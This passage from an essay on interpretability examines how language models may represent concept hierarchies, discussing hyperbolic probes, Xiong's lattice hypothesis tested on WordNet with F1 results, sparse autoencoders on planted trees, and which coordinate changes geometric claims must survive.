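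A more informative test would fit two probes to the same hidden states, one mapping them into flat space and the other into a hyperbolic ball, and compare how well each predicts WordNet distances in held-out branches. The flat probe should use squared distance, which is proportional to the number of steps between two concepts in the tree if the steps are orthogonal and equally long. With only five dimensions, the hyperbolic probe would have an advantage simply because the target is a tree, even if the model stored that tree in hundreds of flat dimensions. A hyperbolic advantage that persisted when the probes had hundreds of dimensions would be better evidence of curvature.

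Distance alone also doesn't show which of two concepts is broader. *What Survives Composition?* (2026), a survey of hyperbolic networks, uses WordNet to illustrate this difference between proximity and order. A model could place "dog" close to "mammal" without representing that "mammal" is the broader category.

### Concepts as regions

Xiong's lattice hypothesis deals with order directly. It keeps linear directions but uses them for attributes, such as "flies", and treats a concept as the region where several attributes hold. The idea comes from formal concept analysis, a mathematical theory that starts with a table of objects and attributes. Here is an invented one:

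| | Flies | Has feathers | Hunts |
|---|---|---|---|
| dove | yes | yes | no |
| eagle | yes | yes | yes |
| bat | yes | no | yes |
| wolf | no | no | yes |

A formal concept is a set of objects together with all the attributes they share, provided that no other object has all those attributes. The dove and the eagle form one with "flies" and "has feathers". The eagle and the bat form another with "flies" and "hunts". Only the eagle has all three attributes, so it belongs to both concepts. The concepts form a lattice when ordered by inclusion of their object sets, so any two have a most general concept below them (their meet) and a most specific one above them (their join).

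Unlike a tree, a lattice lets a concept have several parents. "Dog" has two parents in WordNet, and a lattice can represent both because a region can lie inside two larger regions.

To apply this to a model, write d<sub>m</sub> for the direction of attribute m and τ<sub>m</sub> for its threshold. The vectors v with v · d<sub>m</sub> ≥ τ<sub>m</sub> form a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary, and a concept with the attributes Y is the overlap of its half-spaces:

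R(Y) = { v : v · d<sub>m</sub> ≥ τ<sub>m</sub> for every m in Y }

Xiong proves that such directions and thresholds always produce a lattice. But the proof uses the vectors only to fill in the yes-or-no table, and any such table produces a lattice, even one filled in using random directions. The existence of a lattice is therefore no evidence about a model, and the hypothesis depends on how well the table matches the real attributes and categories.

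### Testing the lattice on WordNet

Xiong took objects from five parts of WordNet. The model's last hidden states are averaged over the tokens of each name, which allows names with several tokens. Each object's vector is the average of these results over its synonyms, so "German shepherd" and "alsatian" contribute to the same vector. Xiong found the attribute directions with linear discriminant analysis and set each threshold halfway between the average scores of objects with and without the attribute.

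The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of "yes" predictions that are right with the share of true cases found. For Llama 3.1 8B they were:

| Domain | Objects | Attributes | F1, attributes | Random directions | F1, subsumption | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 7,342 | 100 | 82.5 | 45.3 | 77.1 | 47.3 |
| Plants | 7,704 | 145 | 82.4 | 47.3 | 70.4 | 47.6 |
| Food | 2,506 | 184 | 80.1 | 46.4 | 75.4 | 33.3 |
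| Events | 1,009 | 60 | 71.5 | 48.6 | 68.3 | 50.2 |
| Cognition | 2,802 | 107 | 75.0 | 50.1 | 69.6 | 49.8 |

Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B had similar attribute scores, and scores across all three models ranged from about 70 to 83. Scores were less consistent for subsumption, where one concept falls under another, as "dog" does under "animal". Mistral scored only 57.1 on plants, below the 60.5 of a simpler method based on averages.

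Random directions are an easy baseline to beat because they haven't been fitted to anything. Directions fitted to shuffled labels would be a stricter control, and holding out whole branches of the taxonomy would make the test harder to pass.

GPT-4o chose the attributes and supplied the labels. If it labelled sparrows as feathered because they are birds, the label is correct, but the direction for "has feathers" may really be a direction for "bird". The test then can't show that a model builds the category from its attributes. Scoring exceptions separately, using labels that people had checked, would help to distinguish the two. On a good direction for "can fly", for example, penguins should score low and bats should score high.

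The subsumption scores are more independent, because the correct answers come from WordNet. They still rely on the attribute directions, however, and the formula is hard to interpret. Write π<sub>A</sub>(m) for concept A's average score on attribute m, after scaling A's whole list of scores to length one. The degree to which A falls under B is

Σ<sub>m</sub> φ(π<sub>B</sub>(m)) σ(π<sub>A</sub>(m)) / Σ<sub>m</sub> φ(π<sub>B</sub>(m))

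where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>) and φ(x) = log(1 + e<sup>x</sup>). With 100 attributes, the scaling leaves typical scores of only about 0.1 or −0.1. For a concept with half its scores at each value, the formula gives 0.502 for falling under itself and 0.498 for falling under its exact opposite. A cutoff between such values can still classify pairs correctly, but the values themselves say little about how far one concept includes another.

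The tests of meets and joins are less convincing. To find the meet of two concepts, Xiong takes the smaller of their two scores on each attribute, and for the join the larger. This seems backwards. "Bird" scores high on flying and "predator" on hunting, and their meet, "bird of prey", should score high on both, so the meet should take the larger scores. Xiong reports that the method ranks the right answers higher than the baselines do, but the examples suggest that much of its success comes from similarity. The top answers for the meet of "horse" and "zebra" include "pony", "stallion" and "mare", none of which is a zebra. The answers for their join are better and include "equid", "ungulate" and "mammal".

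Xiong acknowledges that cyclic concepts such as the months may not fit the hypothesis. But the attribute test wouldn't reveal this, because even if the months lie on a circle, a flat boundary can separate any single month or season from the rest.

### Planting a known structure

Nobody knows the true geometry in a real model, so it is hard to tell whether a surprising result comes from the model or the method. Researchers can check a method by planting a structure in artificial vectors and seeing whether the method recovers it. Engels and colleagues did this before they looked for circles in language models, and their search found the multi-dimensional features they had planted.

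The same approach can show what a sparse autoencoder does to a hierarchy. In the same seven-word tree, each word has its own orthogonal step of length one, and "flower" is the sum of the steps for organism, plant and flower. A dictionary of the seven steps reconstructs every word perfectly, but so does a dictionary of seven whole-word vectors, one of which points directly at "flower".

| Dictionary | Vectors | In use for "flower" | Average in use per word |
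|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 7 | 3 | 2.4 |
| Whole words | 7 | 1 | 1 |

The penalty favours one feature per whole word, so an autoencoder trained on this data may not learn separate features for the steps, even though we built them into the data. The hierarchy then appears only in the angles between the dictionary vectors. "Flower" and "tree" have a cosine of 0.67, while "flower" and "bird" have a cosine of 0.33. Failing to find a separate feature for the step from "animal" to "mammal" in a real model could therefore be a result of the penalty rather than evidence against orthogonal steps.

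Planting rival structures is just as useful, because a good test should reject them. The vectors that Nava and Wyart built from a co-occurrence curve were in effect a planted rival, and they passed the right-angle test. One could also plant sibling concepts arranged in a circle, a tree in hyperbolic space or a lattice in which concepts have several parents, then add realistic noise and ambiguous words. Planted data can show which structures a test would confuse, though not which structure a language model has.

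### Which differences count

Some disagreements about geometry come from different ideas of what counts as the same representation, so Yao and colleagues want each claim to state which changes of coordinates should leave it true. For example, suppose the unembedding vectors for the days of the week lie evenly on a circle, and we double their second coordinate while halving that of every hidden state. The scores and the model's output stay the same, but the circle becomes an ellipse. The angle between Monday, at (1, 0), and Tuesday grows from 51 to 68 degrees, while the angle between Tuesday and Wednesday shrinks from 51 to 28. The days are still in one plane and in calendar order, so the claim that they form an ordered loop remains true, but the claim that they are evenly spaced is now false.

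Yao and colleagues distinguish three groups of changes, each wider than the one before. The narrowest contains rotations, reflections and shifts. The next also allows rescaling everything by the same factor, and the widest allows any invertible linear change together with a shift. Several claims about concepts fall into place on this scale:

| Claim | Rotation | Uniform rescaling | Any invertible linear change |
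|---|---|---|---|
| The days form a loop in one plane, in order | survives | survives | survives |
| A flat boundary separates feathered animals from the rest | survives | survives | survives |
| "Animal" is at right angles to the step to "mammal" | survives | survives | may fail |
| Distances between vectors equal distances in the tree | survives | may fail | may fail |

On this view, a circle doesn't contradict linearity itself, because an invertible linear map takes planes to planes just as it takes lines to lines.

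Whether steps in the hierarchy are orthogonal depends on the choice of coordinates. If the vectors for the 593 noun concepts that Park and colleagues tested are linearly independent, which is possible in 2,048 dimensions, some change of coordinates makes every step orthogonal to every other. A researcher who chose the coordinates after seeing the concepts could then always make the prediction hold. Park and colleagues chose theirs by whitening with the whole vocabulary, without using WordNet's categories, so their prediction could fail. The result still depends on those coordinates and not only on the model's outputs.

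The permissible changes also differ between parts of the network. Standard attention compares two sets of vectors, called queries and keys, by their dot products. Multiplying the queries by an invertible matrix and the keys by the inverse of its transpose leaves every dot product unchanged, so angles among the keys can change while the model computes the same function. This change doesn't affect the hidden states between layers, so it is no objection to measuring angles there.

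Yao and colleagues accept that training produces one particular set of weights, and that the angles in it are facts whatever other weights would have done. But these facts are only about those weights. To make a broader claim, a researcher would have to retrain the model from different random starting points and check that the same angles appear again.
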